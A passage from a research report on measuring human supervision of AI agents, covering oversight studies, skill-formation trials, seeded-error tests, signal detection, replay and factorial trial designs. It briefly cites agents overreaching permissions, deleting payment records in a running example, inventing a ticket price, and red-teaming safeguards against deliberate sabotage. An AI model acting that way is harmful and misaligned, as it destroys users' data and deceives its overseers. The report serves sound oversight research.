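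These cases come from one laboratory whose staff were looking for failures, so they show how errors escape notice but not how often. Most supervisors have less time to look, so Passi and Singh want employers to give them training, dedicated time and the authority to halt a run. They also want builders to let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a similar interface with 12 people, who found errors faster but did not find more of them.

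### Three months of reviewing an AI tutor

Only one of these studies, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), followed the same supervisors for months. They were eight tutors on a university statistics course whose 159 students used an AI learning assistant. As part of their job, the tutors each read at least five anonymised conversations a week and wrote feedback on the assistant's behaviour. The researchers attended 12 weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave out four questionnaires.

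The workload was manageable and the tutors had plenty of freedom, but they found the work repetitive and doubted that it made any difference. They had reason to doubt it, because the lecturer wanted to assess their feedback before letting it affect students, and the feedback changed the assistant only once. The tutors also lacked a shared standard. One noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another.

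In week nine, the researchers introduced six changes:

| Change | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for choosing conversations | More variety and control | Seven tutors valued it, though the work stayed repetitive |
| Page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Contact with colleagues | Created "a sense of community" |
| Comments on tutors' feedback | A clearer idea of how well they were doing | Helpful, but too infrequent |
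| New instructions for the assistant, based on tutors' feedback | Visible impact | Welcome, but happened only once |
| Button to save conversations for later | More freedom, lighter workload | Little effect on either; one tutor used it to raise cases with colleagues |
| Messages to students | Contact with students | Largely failed, because students were anonymous and couldn't reply |

The last two changes fell short of their main purpose, though some tutors found the messages useful for correcting a specific mistake. Tutors praised the sharing page in the workshop, but on the questionnaire all but one rated the task as less sociable than before or no different. Faas and colleagues suggest that the page made tutors more aware of how little contact the task involved.

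None of the changes removed the tutors' doubts about whether their feedback mattered. Faas and colleagues argue that a better interface can't fix this if the feedback really does have little effect. Someone in charge has to make sure the feedback is used, and also has to decide how the assistant should behave, which a better interface can't settle. The same probably applies to staff who review agents' logs but never hear what happened to their reports.

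The tutors had only about three weeks with the new interface, and the assistant answered students' questions instead of acting on its own. The study also measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught, so it is evidence that supervision can become tedious within one term, but not that the tutors got worse at it.

### Whether relying on AI weakens skill

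Randomised trials have tested part of the claim about skill, mostly by measuring how well people learn something new with AI. The most relevant is Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), done at Anthropic. They gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that was able to write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

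Programmers who had the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The assistant did not make people significantly faster on average, though all of its users finished both tasks and four of the 26 people without it did not. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a supervisor needs most. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them.

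How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
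| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it find or fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI, while the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. But the trial randomised only access to the assistant, and people chose how to use it. Those who asked for explanations may have been better learners anyway, so the trial can't show that asking for explanations protects learning.

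Other trials have had mixed results on whether AI harms learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, access to an assistant raised later scores, measured without AI, by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. A set of trials with 1,222 people instead found a drop of about 0.42 standard deviations. In both, people who asked for explanations or hints did better than those who asked for finished text or solutions, which fits the pattern among Shen and Tamkin's programmers.

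A person can also understand a subject well without knowing what is in a particular program. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who programmed with AI and 26 who programmed without it. Immediately afterwards, 48% of the AI group and 85% of the other group could accurately recall a line of their own code. Seven students in the AI group couldn't recall any of it. Supervisors don't need to remember exact lines, but someone who can't recall any of the code will probably take longer to find a fault in it.

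Evidence over longer periods is weaker. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use in practice were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to the teams of two elite competitions. The study was observational, so the slower improvement may have other causes.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that short trials of this kind don't establish lasting skill loss. They also provide little evidence about experienced supervisors, because failing to learn a new library is different from forgetting how to program. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger effect with agents, which need fewer questions from the user. That is plausible, but they tested only a chat assistant. For now, the trials are better evidence that newcomers who delegate everything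 may not learn to supervise than that experienced supervisors lose the skill.

### Fewer approvals and active watching

One reply to these worries is that they concern a bad way of supervising. People might stay attentive if they watched the agent instead of clicking through prompts, and had to approve only the few actions that matter.

Products can cut the number of permission prompts by letting an agent act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure of 84% fewer prompts in Claude Code with this approach. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, two of them dangerous, and the sandbox removes 84 harmless ones. The share of dangerous requests among those a person sees then rises from 2% to 12.5%. People should find it easier to stay alert at the higher rate, although no trial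 has tested this with agents over a long period.

But removing prompts helps only if the right ones remain. In the database example, the agent deleted the payments on a test copy, where it could act without approval, so a sandbox would have allowed the deletion too. People also find it hard to decide in advance which actions need a prompt. In the experiment on overreach, participants who wrote their own permission rules blocked 25 percentage points less of the overreach than those who decided at prompts (95% confidence interval 10 to 40). This is evidence against leaving the rules to users, but not against using rules that specialists write or classifiers that screen each action.

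The main evidence for active watching is that experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often than beginners. This shows that they look at what the agent is doing, but usage records can't show how many serious mistakes they miss. In the flight simulation, people watched well only when they had no other task, and few developers will do nothing else for several hours. Watching closely is more realistic for a short, risky stretch, such as moving a live website to a new database, than for a run that lasts all afternoon.

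## How the three jobs could be measured

To measure how well people supervise agents, researchers need to know which mistakes occurred and what would have happened if nobody had stepped in. They have tried some of the designs below, mostly in short experiments or with AI systems as supervisors, but others are still proposals.

### Why counting interventions misleads

If the developer in the database example had stepped in only once all day, there could be several reasons. A better agent might have kept the old payments without being told to. A better plan might have specified from the start that the performance times were in London time and that every payment had to be kept. Or she might have gone to lunch at one o'clock and missed the deletion. The number of interruptions would be the same in all three cases, but in the last one the company would lose 312 payments.

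A high count is just as ambiguous, since it can come from a bad agent, a vague plan or a nervous supervisor. Counting messages doesn't help much either. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One described long exchanges in which the user mostly wrote "yes", "no" and requests to fix whatever hadn't worked.

### A measure for each job

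| Job | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Success rate with the person's plan, minus the rate with a one-sentence goal | Partly tried, in experiments on editing an agent's plan |
| Checking | Share of errors the person catches, and share of sound work the person rejects | Tried in short experiments |
| Interrupting | Time from the first wrong action to the stop | Proposal for coding agents |
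| Interrupting | Share of interruptions that improve the result | Tried with AI supervisors |

Researchers could also remove one part of a plan at a time. In Anthropic's second proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the agents started with 59 intermediate milestones. Repeating the run without the milestones would help show how much that part of the human planning contributed.

The share of errors caught is the p in the rule for checking intervals. To calculate it, researchers need to know how many errors there were, so they either plant errors or wait for natural ones to surface. They also need to count how often people reject sound work, because a person who rejects everything catches every error. Speed and confidence need to be measured separately from error detection, since both rose without better detection in the last study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues.

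When researchers measure how long supervisors take to stop errors, they should count a missed error as lasting until the end of the run. Suppose one supervisor stops two errors out of ten, each after one minute, and another stops all ten, each after five minutes. If researchers average only the stopped errors, the first supervisor looks five times faster despite missing eight errors.

Interrupting is the hardest of the three jobs to measure, because nobody sees how the run would have continued without the interruption. Researchers can estimate whether the interruption helped by replaying the run without it.

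### A seeded-error test with 36 programmers

Dissanayake and colleagues tested how people check an agent's code by planting defects in it. Thirty-six people each used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a defect that the tests missed. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

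They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. Beginners in Python fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. People who often used agents did no better than people who rarely did.

| Average per task | Silent defect fixed | Silent defect missed |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, first round (1 to 5) | 4.30 | 4.12 |
| Confidence, second round (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 3.94 |
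| How thoroughly they felt they had checked (1 to 5) | 4.14 | 3.49 |
| Time on the task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Share of time without typing | 62.2% | 42.5% |

Confidence was almost useless as a measure. People rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 79% of the cases where they had missed the defect. Feeling thorough was a somewhat better sign, but finding a defect probably makes people feel thorough, and fixing it takes time, so finding the defect may explain part of the differences in both thoroughness and time spent. People who found the defect spent more of their time reading or thinking rather than typing, which is a good reason not to treat activity as attention. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish people who found the defect from those who missed it.

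The test also changed the behaviour it measured. Between the two rounds, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain some of the increase. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between, and the second figure comes from just six people. If the pattern is real, a supervisor who has just learned of a planted error will do unusually well on the next one, but the effect will fade quickly.

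### Sensitivity and the threshold for stopping

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person must tell real signs of trouble from noise. The following example is invented.

Researchers could show a supervisor 100 runs with a planted error and 100 sound runs. If the supervisor stopped 70 of the faulty runs and 15 of the sound ones, the hit rate would be 70% and the false-alarm rate 15%. Neither rate measures skill by itself, because someone who stopped every run would have a hit rate of 100%.

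Signal detection theory combines the two. It assumes that each run makes the supervisor suspicious to some degree, and that the supervisor stops any run that passes a fixed threshold. Suspicion across sound runs is assumed to follow a bell curve, and suspicion across faulty runs a curve of the same shape centred on a higher level. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations.

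Only 15% of sound runs pass the threshold, so it lies 1.04 standard deviations above the centre of their curve. Since 70% of faulty runs pass it, it lies 0.52 below the centre of theirs. The centres are therefore 1.56 apart. If z is the function that turns a proportion into standard deviations,

d′ = z(0.70) − z(0.15) = 0.52 − (−1.04) = 1.56

A d′ of zero means the supervisor does no better than guessing. With 100 runs of each kind, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 1.2 to 2.0, so the test could distinguish a good supervisor from a poor one, but not between two supervisors of similar ability.

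If only 5% of real runs are faulty, then 1,000 real runs include 50 faulty ones, and the supervisor stops 35 of them. The supervisor also stops 15% of the 950 sound runs, or about 142. Of these 177 stops, 35 are warranted, or about 20%, compared with 70 of 85, or 82%, in the test. The supervisor is equally skilled in both cases, but the share is lower in real use because faulty runs are much rarer.

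A supervisor with the same sensitivity could also stop more or fewer runs:

| Supervisor | Faulty runs stopped | Sound runs stopped | d′ | Warranted stops if 5% of runs are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick to stop | 85% | 30% | 1.56 | 13% |
| The example | 70% | 15% | 1.56 | 20% |
| Reluctant to stop | 31% | 2% | 1.56 | 45% |

A manager who looked only at the last column would prefer the reluctant supervisor, even though that supervisor misses more than two thirds of the faulty runs. Being right about one stop in five can still be a good rate, because in the earlier example stopping was worthwhile whenever the chance of trouble was above one in fifteen.

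A supervisor may have a low d′ because signs of trouble weren't visible in time or because the supervisor couldn't recognise them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes between these two problems. Researchers could tell them apart by showing the same errors to similar people on different displays.

### Why planted errors may differ from natural ones

The result depends heavily on which errors the researchers choose. In the Python experiment, participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in one task and 8% in another, so a company could make its supervisors look very good or very bad by its choice of errors.

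Planted errors can be too easy to find. When an agent makes a natural mistake, its summary is usually consistent with the mistake. One agent, for example, invented a ticket price and presented it as part of its answer. If a researcher secretly changes a file, the agent's summary no longer matches it, and the mismatch may reveal the error. Natural errors also tend to occur where the supervisor isn't looking. A developer who forgot to mention a requirement will probably forget to check it too, but an outsider doesn't have the same blind spot and may plant an error somewhere the developer will check.

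The 70% hit rate could fall in real use if faults are rarer, because people who find a fault in every second run have a reason to keep looking but may stop if they find one in only every twenty. Researchers can plant errors at a realistic rate, but at 5% they need 2,000 runs to include 100 faulty ones.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes planting errors in everyday work and calls any that are missed direct evidence of degraded judgement. One miss is weak evidence, because the supervisor in the example misses 30% of errors even when performing well. To reliably detect a drop from 70% to 50% in the share of errors caught, a company would need about 90 planted errors before the drop and 90 after. It would also need a dependable way to remove any planted errors that nobody caught.

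The best compromise is probably to copy errors from real failures, plant them rarely, and compare the share that supervisors catch with the share of natural errors they turn out to have caught.

### Replaying a run with and without the intervention

To estimate what an intervention was worth, researchers can return to the moment just before it and let the run continue both ways:

value = success rate with the intervention − success rate without it

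They have to repeat each version several times, because the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, did this with AI models as supervisors. Small agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop, handling refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. For each of 62 failed runs, a supervising model chose one step and an action to replace the agent's own. The program restored the shop to its exact state before that step and carried out the new action, then the original agent finished the task alone. Canale and Soulis ran five continuations with the replacement and five with the agent's original action.

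The second set matters because some failed runs succeed on a second try. Of the runs restarted at a random step with nothing changed, 27.7% succeeded. Without the comparison, the supervisor would have received credit for those successes.

In one run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and sent an incomplete email. When seven models corrected the email, all five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five with the original email, so the correction raised the success rate by 80 percentage points. Another model changed a refund one step earlier. None of its five continuations succeeded, compared with three of five with the original refund. The change lowered the success rate by 60 percentage points, although it might have seemed sensible to someone reading the log.

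Canale and Soulis also tested live supervision, in which a model saw each irreversible action before it was taken and could replace one per run. The model didn't know whether the run would fail, and 25 of the runs included were likely to succeed. After a deduction of five points per intervention, the best supervisor had a net gain of 29.1 points. GPT-6.1 Sol improved failed runs by 45.2 points when it could read the whole record, but by only 30.6 points when it supervised live. Someone who explains a failure well afterwards may therefore be worse at preventing it, though none of the other three models tested both ways showed a significant gap.

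Researchers could apply the same method to the developer's stop at 13:10. They would restore the test copy, the files and the model's text, then give the agent her correction in half the continuations and let it carry on deleting payments in the other half. But even without that stop, she might have noticed the missing payments that afternoon, when the agent compared the two databases. If nobody supervises the continuations, the replay could overstate the effect of her stop by counting a loss she would have prevented anyway. Someone, or a model standing in for her, therefore has to keep checking the agent's work in both halves.

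Replay also has to restore everything that affects later events, including things the log doesn't show. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) shows formally that, when it does, the average difference between continuations equals the value of the decision. *RESCUE* tests whether robot runs are restored faithfully by switching off all randomness and confirming that the restored run repeats the original. An agent run may be impossible to restore if it sent real emails or used a model that its developer has since withdrawn.

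With five continuations of each kind, the margin of error for a single intervention can be as large as 62 percentage points. Averaging over 100 interventions reduces it to about six points, before allowing for differences between the interventions. Replay is therefore better for judging a supervisor or a policy than for judging a single intervention.

Interventions can also overlap. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) surveys methods that remove one event from a run and repeat the rest. If either of two warnings would have saved a run, removing only one changes nothing, so each appears to have no effect. Some methods therefore use Shapley values, which average an event's contribution over every order in which the events could be added and would give each warning half the credit.

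*Bridge Evidence* (2026) measures the value of a search result by deleting it from a set of ten and rerunning the agent from that point. Removing a person's message would work the same way, but this kind of replay is still a proposal for human interventions in long agent runs.

### A trial with eight conditions

Replay values one intervention at a time. To find out how much each of the three jobs contributes, researchers could run a factorial trial, in which every job is either present or absent:

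- With human planning, the agent starts from a person's full instructions. Without it, the agent gets a one-sentence goal.
- With human checking, a person examines the results between turns and can correct the agent. Without it, nobody sees them until the end.
- With human interrupting, a person watches the live log and can stop a turn. Without it, there is no stop button.

These choices give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditions, and researchers assign runs to them at random. "Absent" means that no person does the job. The agent still plans and tests its own work, so the trial measures what people add. The success rates below are invented.

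| | No human plan | Human plan |
|---|---|---|
| No checking or interrupting | 40% | 60% |
| Interrupting only | 44% | 64% |
| Checking only | 50% | 66% |
| Checking and interrupting | 58% | 70% |

The average effect of planning is the mean of the right-hand column minus the mean of the left, or 65% − 48% = 17 percentage points. The same calculation gives 9 points for checking and 5 for interrupting. Every run counts towards all three estimates, so one trial can replace three separate ones.

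The trial also shows interactions, where one job changes the value of another. Checking adds 12 points on average without a human plan and 6 points with one, an interaction of −6, possibly because a good plan prevents some of the errors that checking would catch.

Simpler trials can mislead because the three jobs interact. When people do all three, success rises from 40% to 70%, a gain of 30 points. Adding each job alone to an unsupervised agent gives gains of 20, 10 and 4 points, which total 34. Removing each job alone from the full team gives losses of 12, 6 and 4 points, which total 22, so neither method divides the 30 points correctly.

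The full trial is a proposal, but the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment tested a smaller version that crossed two factors, plan editing and control over actions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing AI systems alone, people alone and the two together. The AI-only and full-team conditions are two of the eight conditions in the factorial trial. The other six would help explain the gap between their results.

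### When people refuse to work without AI

Any such trial has to remove the human or the AI from some of the work, and people may not cooperate. METR (2026) had this problem in its own research.

In METR's first trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The models are now long out of date, but the result is still a strong reason not to rely on people's own estimates of how much time they save.

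METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One developer didn't finish any of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

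Trials can understate the time AI saves if developers withhold tasks. Suppose every task takes ten hours by hand, and AI halves the time on 40% of tasks and doesn't change the rest. The true saving is 20%. If developers withhold three quarters of the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will measure a saving of about 7%.

Parallel work caused another problem, because developers did other things while an agent ran and found it hard to report their time. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand. With an agent, it takes four hours from start to finish but only 40 minutes of the developer's attention. A trial of supervision has to report both elapsed time and attention, because in this example the task takes a third longer while the developer spends 78% less time on it.

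METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, avoids much of this. Everyone worked on the same task, speeding up a model-training script, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Nobody had to work without AI, and the eight-hour limit counted only active human time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot measured the benefit of a better model, so it doesn't show how much people contribute to the model's work.

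Developers in the eight-condition trial might make the opposite refusal. Few would let an agent work on an important project without being able to interrupt it, so they would submit only safe tasks, and the trial would underestimate the value of interrupting. Assigning fixed tasks on disposable copies of projects would solve this, but supervisors would then know less about the project than they do at work.

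### Cost, grading and ageing

Reliably detecting a main effect of ten percentage points would take about 800 runs, or 100 per condition, if success rates are near 50%. A person would be involved in 700 of those runs. If each took an hour of that person's time, pay at METR's two rates would total between $35,000 and $105,000. Detecting the −6 interaction in the example would take about 8,700 runs, so a first trial should aim at the main effects and treat the interactions as suggestive. Using the same tasks in every condition would somewhat reduce the number of runs needed.

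A study's result can depend on how the runs are graded. For the database move, a grader that ran only the website's tests would pass a run that had deleted the payments. A better grader would compare every record and confirm that the old database was unchanged. Canale and Soulis graded this way, comparing the shop's final state with the correct one down to the cent. When success is a matter of judgment, graders shouldn't know which condition produced the work.

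In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capability. A trial that graded such models by benchmark standards could suggest that people add little, even though an employer might find the work unusable without human help.

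Results also go out of date quickly. At the rate Kinniment and colleagues measured, time horizons grow more than fivefold in the nine months a trial might take from design to publication. Test material goes out of date too. When Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, 210 attempts produced only three that recurred on fresh attempts, and none of those was stable enough to use.

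Researchers can, however, reuse the written plans. Running them with each new model, alongside the one-sentence goals, would update the estimate for planning without further human work. People have to repeat the checks and interruptions, because these respond to what a particular agent did.

### What companies could record

Trials are slow, and companies already hold much of the relevant data. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for the automation of AI research and its effects. Several of them concern what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. The feasibility ratings are also from Chan and colleagues. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index instead rates how much of the work AI does.

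| Metric | What the company records | Feasibility | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | Share of time spent on each activity, such as writing code, directing agents or reviewing their output | Moderate | Misses mental effort and thinking away from the screen |
| Oversight retrospectives | Share of AI output with defects, by level of review, and time until discovery | Low to moderate | Misses defects that nobody finds |
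| Oversight red-teaming | Share of deliberate sabotage attempts that the company's safeguards detect | Low to moderate | Tests may be unrealistic |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as starting a training run, and who oversaw it | Low to moderate | Staff may understate AI's role |
| Permission lists | Actions that AI may take, and the approval each requires | Moderate to high | Practice may differ from the rules |
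| Staff surveys | Reported speed-ups, and how much AI helps with oversight | High | People misjudge their own speed |

The first metric would measure meta-work as a share of working time, whereas Anthropic's study of its own staff measured it as a share of sessions. Software would classify what is on a researcher's screen, which raises privacy concerns. More time spent reviewing doesn't necessarily mean better oversight, for the same reason that more interventions don't.

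The retrospectives come closest to measuring whether checking works, and Chan and colleagues expect them to take the most effort. Companies would sample code changes, data analyses and records of training runs, note what kind of review each received, and track defects by severity. Teams probably review risky work most carefully, so heavily reviewed work could have more defects than work that nobody read, even if the reviews were excellent. A company could avoid this misleading comparison by randomly assigning some low-risk output to light or thorough review.

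Most of these metrics are proposals, and outsiders would struggle to verify the figures. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests a partial remedy, because METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

### A standard log of interventions

A shared format would make different teams' records easier to compare. The proposed format below is filled in for the developer's stop in the database example.

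| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Run and turn, with versions of the model and scaffold | Database move, turn 4 |
| Who stepped in: a person, another AI system or an automatic rule | The developer |
| Type: change of plan, correction, interruption, refused approval, answer to a check-in or takeover | Interruption |
| What prompted it | A deletion command in the live log |
| Reason, written at the time | The accountants need these payments |
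| Time of the first wrong action | 13:09 |
| Time of the intervention | 13:10 |
| What the agent was about to do | Delete the remaining old payments |
| Saved state | Copy of the test database, the files and the model's text |
| What the person changed | Told the agent to restore the payments and attach them to a placeholder customer |
| Person's time | Ten minutes |
| One-time fix or recurring oversight | One-time, if it becomes a standing instruction |
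| Result, added later | Every payment present in the final comparison |

The scaffold could fill in most of this log automatically, so the person would only need to write the reason. The saved state makes a replay possible. The entry on one-time fixes follows the distinction between H_cap and H_run in the *MatHarness* project, which comes closest to having such a log so far.

The log also has to cover supervision that led to no intervention: the time spent on the original plan, every check that found nothing, and the hours when somebody was watching, which the Dublin project's list left out. It should also record errors that surface later and whether anyone was watching when they happened. A reader could then tell a run without interventions under an attentive supervisor from one that nobody was watching.
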